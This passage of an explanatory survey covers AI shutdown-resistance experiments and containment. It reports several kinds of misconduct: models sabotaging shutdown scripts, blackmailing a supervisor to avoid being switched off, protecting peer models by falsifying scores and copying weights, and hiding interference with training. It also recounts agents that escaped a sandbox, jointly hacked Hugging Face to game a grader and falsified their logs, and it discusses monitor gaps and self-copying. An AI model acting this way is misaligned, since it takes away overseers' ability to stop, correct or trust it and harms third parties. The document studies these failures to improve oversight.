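Thornley's remedy needs to be tested on harder tasks than coin collecting. Cullen and colleagues plan to try it on agents that use computers, and to compare how well POST and other trained conditions carry over to new situations. The comparison matters because the remedy would be a poor backup if it were as hard to instill reliably as good values. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any recorded agent run into a shutdown test, which could allow such comparisons on realistic work.

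A more capable system might recognise a test and behave differently outside it. Thornley's proofs would still apply to such a system if its preferences met his conditions, but developers can't yet tell from a model's weights whether its preferences meet them.

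## What tests of shutdown resistance have found

To test for shutdown resistance, researchers typically give a model a task, tell it partway through to stop, and record what it does. A model that carries on may be putting its task first, or it may be confused about whether the order is genuine or which instruction takes priority. It may also be preserving itself, meaning it would avoid being switched off even when staying on didn't help with its task. Most of the disagreement about these tests is over which explanation fits the results.

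### Models of late 2026

*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, is the broadest of the recent studies. The researchers used 150 recordings of programming work: 50 bug fixes, 50 hard command-line tasks and 50 sessions in which real developers worked with an AI assistant. They replayed each recording up to a chosen point, inserted a shutdown request and noted how the model responded. They tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

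Models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on the bug fixes, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. A model failed if it refused to stop, postponed stopping or took another step of the task. The researchers also ran the first two sets of tasks without the signature check, and planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read as they worked.

| Model | Failed to stop, developers' sessions | Failed to stop, command-line tasks | Same tasks, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
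|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Across the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, the failure rate was about 2% with the signature check and 12% without it. Doubt about who sent the request probably explains part of that gap, and models have good reason to treat unsigned requests with caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always obeyed genuine requests, but it also obeyed most of the planted ones, so anyone who could insert text into its input could usually halt it. However, in 77% of the failures without a signature check, the model kept working without raising an objection.

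In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures, or roughly 175 cases in 21,000 trials, came after the model had checked the request's signature and learned that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. About a fifth of the failures in the developers' sessions look more like slips, because the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

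The researchers used another AI model to sort the reasons that models gave. In 39% of failures on the command-line tasks, the model complained that the request looked suspicious, and in 22% it said that the task came first. None of the named categories was self-preservation. But in about half of the failures on the bug fixes, the model gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be what caused the behaviour.

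These rates are low, but the test measures only how a model responds after it receives a shutdown request. A model that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score. A model can also obey stop orders and still exceed its limits. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never ignored a verified shutdown request, yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the same model, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of trials on difficult or impossible tasks. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

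### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

Earlier tests produced much more resistance. Palisade Research, an organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published its first results in July 2025. The full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials.

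Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would trigger a script that shut its machine down. The model could accept the shutdown and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere with the script and continue. The researchers counted a run as resistance only if the interference worked and the model went on to further problems.

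According to Ukrainian News, eight of the thirteen models resisted shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when they had no instruction to allow it, and six still did so when explicitly told to allow it. Thorstad gives rates of 88% to 95% without the instruction for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Putting the instruction in the user's message lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but had much less effect on Grok 4.

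| What Grok 4 had been told | Trials in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 92.6% |
| Allow shutdown, in the user's message | 72% |
| Allow shutdown, in the system prompt | 97% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 2% |

Operators give a model standing instructions in the system prompt, which comes before any user's message. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models consistently obeyed an instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

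### Clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The user had asked the model both to solve the maths problems and to allow shutdown, without saying which mattered more. The team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, so their figures include harmless steps such as saving answers and are not comparable with Palisade's.

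Gemini complied with shutdown 7% of the time with no warning, and 84% of the time when the user's first message said that a shutdown might come and told the model to allow it. Compliance reached 100% when the message also said that shutdown took priority over everything else and that the model should keep requesting problems. It stayed at 100% when the team said the model would be wiped and replaced with a newer one. The same two wordings also produced full compliance from o3 and the smaller o4-mini, in 500 trials each.

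In another version, the shutdown order came only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models always complied, even without clarified instructions. This is the best evidence in these experiments against self-preservation, because a goal of staying on would give a model as much reason to resist after finishing as before.

A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated part of the work on o4-mini with Palisade's code. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 trials, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. With DeepMind's wording, it resisted in none. Seeing no resistance in 100 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and seeing none in 1,000 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%.

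One reader of the DeepMind post objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis, arguing that the models correctly worked out that being shut down would stop them from finishing the task. The reader said that theorists had warned about this reasoning for years, and that a clear instruction merely outweighed it. Instructions can also cover only the kinds of resistance that somebody has thought of. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that reasoning from a task the user has just set differs from a general tendency to stay on, and that the maths test is no longer evidence of that general tendency.

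Both could be right. The DeepMind results show that self-preservation isn't needed to explain what happened in this test. But an agent that disables a shutdown script to finish its work is hard to stop whether or not it is trying to preserve itself, and operators will sometimes write ambiguous instructions.

### What the maths test can support

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but gives four reasons to doubt that this makes future systems likely to resist while causing a catastrophe. Finishing the maths problems would not have harmed anyone. The experiment was a single study of a single task. Most of the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from one model, Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. The DeepMind team had also removed the effect by making the instructions clearer.

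The models were doing arithmetic when they were told to shut down, so they had almost nothing to weigh against finishing. They might behave differently if people could be hurt. But the test also gave them little reason to resist, and several resisted anyway.

His objection to a single task is now somewhat weaker, because *ShutdownMod* covers much more varied work and still found failures, though at lower rates, in several models from different companies. Grok 4's successor, Grok 4.6, did well on it. Besides Grok 4, o4-mini also resisted shutdown in Palisade's study, at a rate of 23.4%. Clear instructions seem to prevent most resistance but not all of it, since some models in *ShutdownMod* kept working after confirming a direct order to stop.

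### A robot dog with a shutdown button

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the test on a physical robot. A language model steered a robot dog as it patrolled a room, using pictures from the robot's camera and sending it movement commands. The room had a large red button labelled as the dog's shutdown control. When a person pressed it, the robot would shut down at the model's next action.

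The model detected the person pressing the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, for instance by interfering with the software that would carry it out. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made such resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

The robot dog experiment is better evidence about shutdown buttons that work through software the model can reach than about whether robots are hard to stop. A camera showed the model that someone had pressed the button, whereas a line of text did this in the maths test. In the reported example of resistance, the model changed software, which it could have done without a robot body. A button wired directly to the motors' power supply would have stopped the dog before the model could take another action.

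Ten trials are also too few to show whether interference is more or less common on the physical robot than in the simulation, though they do show that it can occur on a real machine. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. If the true rate on the physical robot were 52%, as in the simulation, ten trials would still produce three or fewer cases of interference about one time in seven.

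*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 30 November 2026) comes closer to testing physical resistance, although nobody tried to switch the robot off. It put models in charge of a simulated armed robot whose only job was to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, never shot anyone. A technician who walks up to a robot to stop it also obstructs its task, so the result is a reason to test models with people physically in the way.

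### Blackmail

In the best-known test, an AI model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. Anthropic first reported that Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from different companies in several such scenarios. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

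According to Anthropic, these models acknowledged the ethical problem in their written reasoning before they went ahead, so they had not simply misunderstood a shutdown order. But the prompts may have encouraged this behaviour. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind traced such results largely to wording that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that wording, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell almost to nothing. The team also noted that businesses hardly ever use such wording in their prompts.

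Anthropic has a different explanation, which is compatible with DeepMind's. The company blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* (2026). A model trained on thousands of stories about threatened machines may continue a similar story the way such stories usually go. Claude 4 was also the first model family that Anthropic checked for misalignment during training, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic then changed its safety training, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation.

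A model that gets a perfect score on a well-known scenario may still fail an unfamiliar one. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in more recent models. In one scenario, an AI research agent learns that its team is about to train a model in a way that would remove the model's ability to report on itself, and that the team has overruled the agent's objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Most of the other models also interfered in at least some runs, but only Kimi K2.6 among them hid it, in one run.

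Nobody was shutting Gemini down in that scenario, and in *ShutdownMod* the same model nearly always stopped when asked. A model can apparently reliably obey orders about itself and still work against people's decisions about something else. Lynch and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

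### Protecting other models

Computer scientists at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether models would protect one another. In their study, which Kahn describes, seven models each worked for a fictional AI company, either assessing another model's performance or managing the files that held that model's weights. If a model did this job as asked, the company would shut the other model down. During the work, each model came across documents that explained this and described its past dealings with the other model.

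All seven models protected the other model at significant rates. Some inflated its scores, interfered with its shutdown or copied its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the job and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Models still protected the other model when the two had a history of bad dealings, but less strongly.

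Putting the task first can't explain this, because the models abandoned the task or falsified their work on it. DeepMind's explanation of the blackmail results doesn't fit well either, because Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. The researchers don't know the right explanation, but they suggest several, including role-play, imitation of human loyalty in the training data, and safety training that taught the models to avoid harm and may have led them to avoid harming other AI systems too. Claude's open refusal fits the last explanation.

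Models also resisted their own shutdown more often when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had information about another model, and in 1% when it did not. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026) found a similar jump in a separate experiment, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Such large increases from one change in the scenario are hard to reconcile with a fixed drive to survive. Tests of a single model could therefore miss resistance that appears when several agents work together, as companies increasingly have them do.

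This study may matter more for stopping a misaligned system than those in which a model protects only itself, because several proposals for controlling AI rely on one model to watch another and report it. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, relays the researchers' warning that such monitors might be reluctant to recommend a shutdown. The scenarios were fictional, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also copied weights frequently when the team ran it in software that companies use for real agents.

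### Training data that changes attitudes to shutdown

A model's attitude to shutdown may also change as a side effect of training on something else. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) describes an automated search for ordinary-looking training data that changes how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. The search proposed datasets of about 150 questions and answers, trained a small model on each one, and kept those that changed its behaviour in ways not obviously connected to the data.

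One study produced 6,575 datasets that encouraged one of eight kinds of behaviour, including resistance to shutdown. Many had the same effect on larger models and on models from other families. Machine learning researchers examined 64 datasets and picked which of two behaviours each would produce. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading AI model was right 86% of the time.

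Ye and colleagues scored the models' written answers to questions, and a model that writes that it would resist being switched off may not do so when it has the chance. They also searched deliberately for training data that produces such answers, so the results don't show how often it turns up by accident. The results do show that a developer can't rule out the problem by having people read the training data. Unlike resistance that comes from an unfinished task, an attitude learned from training data could persist from one task to the next.

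### A test that would separate the explanations

In most of these experiments, shutting down the model also ends its task, so resistance could be a way to keep the model running or to finish the task. A better test would separate these two explanations by varying whether the shutdown order would end the model, the task or both.

| Order to the model | If it puts its task first | If it is confused | If it preserves itself |
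|---|---|---|---|
| Leave this task unfinished and start another | Resists | Resists only when the order is unclear | Complies |
| Shut down now, and another model will finish the task | Complies | Resists only when the order is unclear | Resists |
| Shut down now that the task is finished | Complies | Resists only when the order is unclear | Resists |

Each order should come in a vague version and a clear one, with a signature the model can check. If confusion causes the resistance, it should disappear in the clear version. The DeepMind team already tried the order in the last row on three models from 2025 and found no resistance.

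Such a test would need many trials, because resistance is now rare. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 independent trials of each version. That is practical with recorded work, as *ShutdownMod* showed, but it would be slow and expensive on physical robots.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for self-preservation by testing whether a model's view on replacing an existing system with a better one changes when the model itself has something to lose. A perfectly consistent model would score 0%. Most models scored well above that, although a version of Claude Sonnet scored 3.5%. The bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better, so that either choice could be defended. This method doesn't rely on a model's own account of its motives, but it measures the model's opinions rather than whether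 it would interfere with a shutdown.

Models sometimes treat a task as a possible test. In a third of its failures on the first version of the DeepMind team's maths test, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Using recordings of real work reduces this problem. Two AI judges estimated the probability that transcripts came from a test. Their estimates averaged 79% for *ShutdownMod*'s developer sessions, about the same as the 81% for genuine conversations. The bug fixes and command-line tasks scored 95% or more.

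Researchers would also need to know that their test can detect self-preservation. They could train some models to value their own continued operation, perhaps with datasets like Ye's, and mix them in with ordinary ones. If the test could not identify the trained models, a result of zero for the others would be very weak evidence that they lack self-preservation.

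## Whether a system can be kept inside a closed computing environment

A system that resists shutdown can do little harm if it can't reach anything outside its own computer. Researchers call this kind of isolation boxing or confinement. It is the strictest form of containment, and it would work whatever the system's goals were, as long as the barriers held. Researchers identified its main difficulties years before any system needed confining. The most serious real escape came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment and broke into another company's servers.

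### Systems that only answer questions

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analyses Oracle AI, a proposal for a system that only answers questions. People might ask it how to treat a disease, then decide for themselves whether to follow its advice. According to LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI*, the paper discusses physical security, which questions are safe to ask, utility indifference and other methods of control.

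Perfect physical security would not be enough to contain an oracle, because it affects the world through its answers. A very capable one might get its operators to give it more control by pretending to be benevolent, or by bribing or blackmailing them. It might also give answers that looked helpful but had side effects that eventually led to its release.

Operators could keep a system contained by letting no information out, but then they would learn nothing from it and might as well switch it off. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless".

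People can limit an oracle's output to varying degrees between silence and free conversation. Suppose chemists have twenty candidate drugs they already consider safe to test, and they ask the oracle only which one to try first. The worst answer wastes a trial. If they let it write a page of text, it could describe a molecule that nobody understands, or make a persuasive case for giving it internet access. Choosing from a fixed list is much safer, but somebody has to write the list, so this method suits only problems that people already partly understand.

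In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy considered the more practical case of developers testing a system with abilities as general as a person's. They defined containment as preventing the system from tampering with its surroundings without permission and making sure that what developers observe during the test is accurate. They thought existing proposals were too burdensome for competing companies to adopt, and argued that lighter measures could still reduce the risk. They wanted work to start early so that the first attempt would not have to be perfect.

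Testing an agent usually requires more openings in the box than questioning an oracle, because the agent needs tools. An agent that writes software, for example, has to install packages that other people wrote. An opening is less dangerous if somebody watches it. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of containment, lists detecting what passes between the system and people as one purpose of a box.

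### A proof about checking programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that strict containment is impossible even in theory. A journal published a later version in 2021.

Their argument concerns an imagined checker called Harm. Given any program and any input, Harm always answers correctly whether running the program on that input would harm people. The proof shows that no such checker can exist:

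1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any harmless program *T* and an input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when *T* finishes.
4. Harm could therefore tell us whether *T* finishes, for any *T* and *I*.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

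The proof is sound, but it is about all possible programs. *On Controllability of AI*, which is otherwise pessimistic about control, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". A program that adds two numbers and stops, for example, is clearly harmless. A checker could also answer "not sure", and operators could refuse to run any program that got that answer. They would reject some harmless programs, but they would not run a harmful one. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved a similar limit on detecting computer viruses, yet antivirus software is still useful.

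Operators can also contain a system without predicting harm. Unplugging a network cable blocks harmful and harmless messages alike. The theorem matters when operators want a filter that lets through everything useful and stops everything dangerous, because no such filter can always be right. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that, in practice, nobody could simulate what a system would do before running it if its input is as complex as the state of the world. Operators of such a system would have to rely on barriers and monitoring, and whether those work depends on the particular machines.

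### What the OpenAI agents were trying to do

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software through a specified flaw. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally prevent them from hacking. It had left one internal service within reach so that agents could install software, and agents used that service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

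OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

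In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, so that they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they had quickly worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the grader would check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's grader made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

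The impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had altered the company's public models or datasets.

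### From the first signs to the shutdown

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent posts the first message to other agents |
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the evaluation, and they let it continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline to rebuild it |
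| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume, and agents regain internet access within about a day |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs and connects its agents to the attack |
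| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the whole family of research models |

About 54 days passed between the first signs that OpenAI staff noticed and the first steps to stop the runs. Nearly eight days passed between the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers and the alert that led OpenAI to act.

The delay was partly due to missed warning signs. The team that saw unusual activity in May did not make its significance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring.

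The records were not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of its actions. All the cases were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the grader rather than people. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to compare without knowing which logs each refers to, but an agent that can falsify any record of its actions is a problem for the second of Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy's tasks.

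The alert on 27 June worked, and responders traced it to the right evaluation and found the message board. The failure was in the decision that followed, when the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two weeks later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face detected the attack much sooner than OpenAI did, using AI software that finds suspicious patterns in security data. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' last action there to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. But Hugging Face could only expel the agents, because it didn't know where they were running, and OpenAI, which could have halted them, didn't know about the attack. The agents kept running for almost six more days, and some attacked OpenAI's own systems.

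Once OpenAI decided to act, it could easily end the agents' runs without their cooperation, because they were all running on computers it controlled. Nobody had asked the agents to stop, so the incident is not evidence about whether they would resist shutdown. The first stops still came five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI reported the research models shut down on 23 July, then found one last version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

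Stopping the agents did not undo what they had done. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and rebuilt the affected computers, while Hugging Face rebuilt servers and replaced stolen passwords and keys. Accounts and passwords left in place could have given agents access again, as had happened on 19 July, when agents using a different unreleased model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI also encrypted the weights of the main research model and withdrew it from use.

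### The 30-minute rule

In August OpenAI announced a new rule for its most severe monitoring alerts. The system pages staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, responders who are unsure would need a reason to let the evaluation continue. In June they looked for a reason to stop it. The June alarm was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33, about five hours before OpenAI began stopping the runs. It would also have come before 14:43, when, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys.

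Half an hour was a reasonable limit for agents working at July's pace. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days. That is an average of about 80 per half hour, and it would have been under 400 even if all the actions had taken place in one day. A larger or faster group could do far more before anyone paused it. OpenAI is therefore working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert, and eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

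The rule depends on a monitor raising the alarm and on staff investigating it carefully. People who receive many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

### A warning or an ordinary security failure

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thinks "rogue" is the wrong word for what happened. He says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the system did what OpenAI asked and found a way to cheat. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

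On this reading, the lesson is mostly about security. Stephen Casper of Harvard University told Scientific American that the test environment did not seem well sandboxed or well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought OpenAI should probably have physically disconnected it from other networks. Recorded Future, a company that sells security services, points out that the agents' techniques were largely familiar and that most of their attempts failed. It argues that OpenAI should have relied more on network isolation and automatic cut-offs when it removed the filters on the models' behaviour.

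Others think the agents' behaviour matters as much as the weak security. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. The findings of Wijk and colleagues support this view. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

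OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra agrees in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last such warning. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls securing test environments alone a "losing battle". Agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motivations, they will look for any remaining holes.

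The security critics are right about July. OpenAI had suitable monitors and didn't use them, and an alert had already reached the people who could have stopped the evaluation. But Cotra's argument is about later models, so better security in July would not have refuted it. The events of early July give her argument some support, because OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and agents found new ones within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

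Changing the agents' behaviour could help a lot. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack the systems around it during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. That may still not be enough when a company runs many agents. If 10% of 10,000 agents would otherwise break out, a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten. In July, one agent's discovery also quickly became available to the rest.

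The evidence about the agents' reasoning has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. There was too much material to read by hand, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not notice these agents lying, but are not confident they would have. The dates and the shutdown are better supported, because Hugging Face's own account confirms that the intrusion took place and ended before OpenAI identified its agents as the source.

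### Other agents that exceeded their limits

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents with internet access had acted against real people or organisations during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the test. Agents took 19 such actions across ten of the runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

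AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no sandbox failed. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, much faster than OpenAI did. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and staff noticed it only through general security monitoring. AISI now plans to watch evaluations as they run and to require testers to justify internet access.

In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project. The incident report had already identified some likely causes: the task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task couldn't be solved within the permitted limits. But in some runs the agent exceeded those limits even though it had the instructions it needed.

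Anthropic has reported incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI developers. These counts depend on how hard companies look and how much they disclose, so they can't show how often agents exceed their limits.

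A model that improves on one test may not improve on another. In OpenAI's own trials, GPT-6 Astra always kept to its authorised target. But AISI found in September that, in simulations, it attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A company that relaxed its containment because of the first result could be making a mistake.

### Whether models can copy themselves

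An agent that escaped its sandbox would be much harder to stop if it also copied its weights to outside computers. OpenAI's list of the key events in its incident does not include any copying of weights.

In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-copying. It divides the task into obtaining money and computers, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy, and keeping the copy running. The models of early 2025 could do many of these steps but did not complete the whole process reliably enough to be a credible threat. These results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The July agents had already done some related steps, such as storing data in outside accounts and running programs on other companies' machines.

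Other tests cover the earlier step of getting out. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which safely measures whether agents can break out of common kinds of sandbox. In April AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators. The agent had not escaped, but such information could help a more capable system deceive or persuade the people running a test.

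A useful new test of self-copying would require an agent to complete the whole process. It would use a model large enough to need a full server, and real obstacles such as payment checks and a provider that closes suspicious accounts. An agent that succeeds at each of four steps half the time would complete all four only about 6% of the time if the steps were independent, so success at each step separately would not be enough. Repeated attempts would raise that chance, so the test would also have to record how many tries the agent got before somebody noticed.

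### Evidence that confinement can hold

The easiest environment to defend has no physical connection to other networks, as Saxe suggested. Before a test, testers would copy in the software the agents need, and afterwards they would carry out the results. This would be inconvenient for companies that run tens of thousands of agents at once, and the agents could still influence people through the results.

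For an environment with connections, the best evidence would come from trying to break out. The attackers should be the most capable models available, with their filters off and something useful to them outside the environment. They should work for days and in large groups, because Wijk and colleagues think a single agent probably would not have managed some of what the July agents did together. People outside the company should run the tests or at least check them.

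Showing through testing that escapes are rare would take many runs. If no agent escapes in 300 independent runs, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, which would mean about 100 escapes among 10,000 agents. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without an escape. Engineers can sometimes get stronger assurance by proving that a small, critical piece of software follows its specification, as they have for the operating system core seL4. Such a proof does not cover mistakes in the specification or flaws in anything outside that software.

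Testers should also plant breaches without telling the staff on duty, then time how long the staff take to notice the breach and halt the agents. In July, staff neither noticed the breach nor halted the agents before the attack on Hugging Face began, and no test of the barrier alone would have revealed that weakness.

These tests would all have to be repeated for each more capable model. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. At that pace, a sandbox's success in containing one model gives little assurance that it would contain a model released six months later.

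## Whether machines could keep a system running without people

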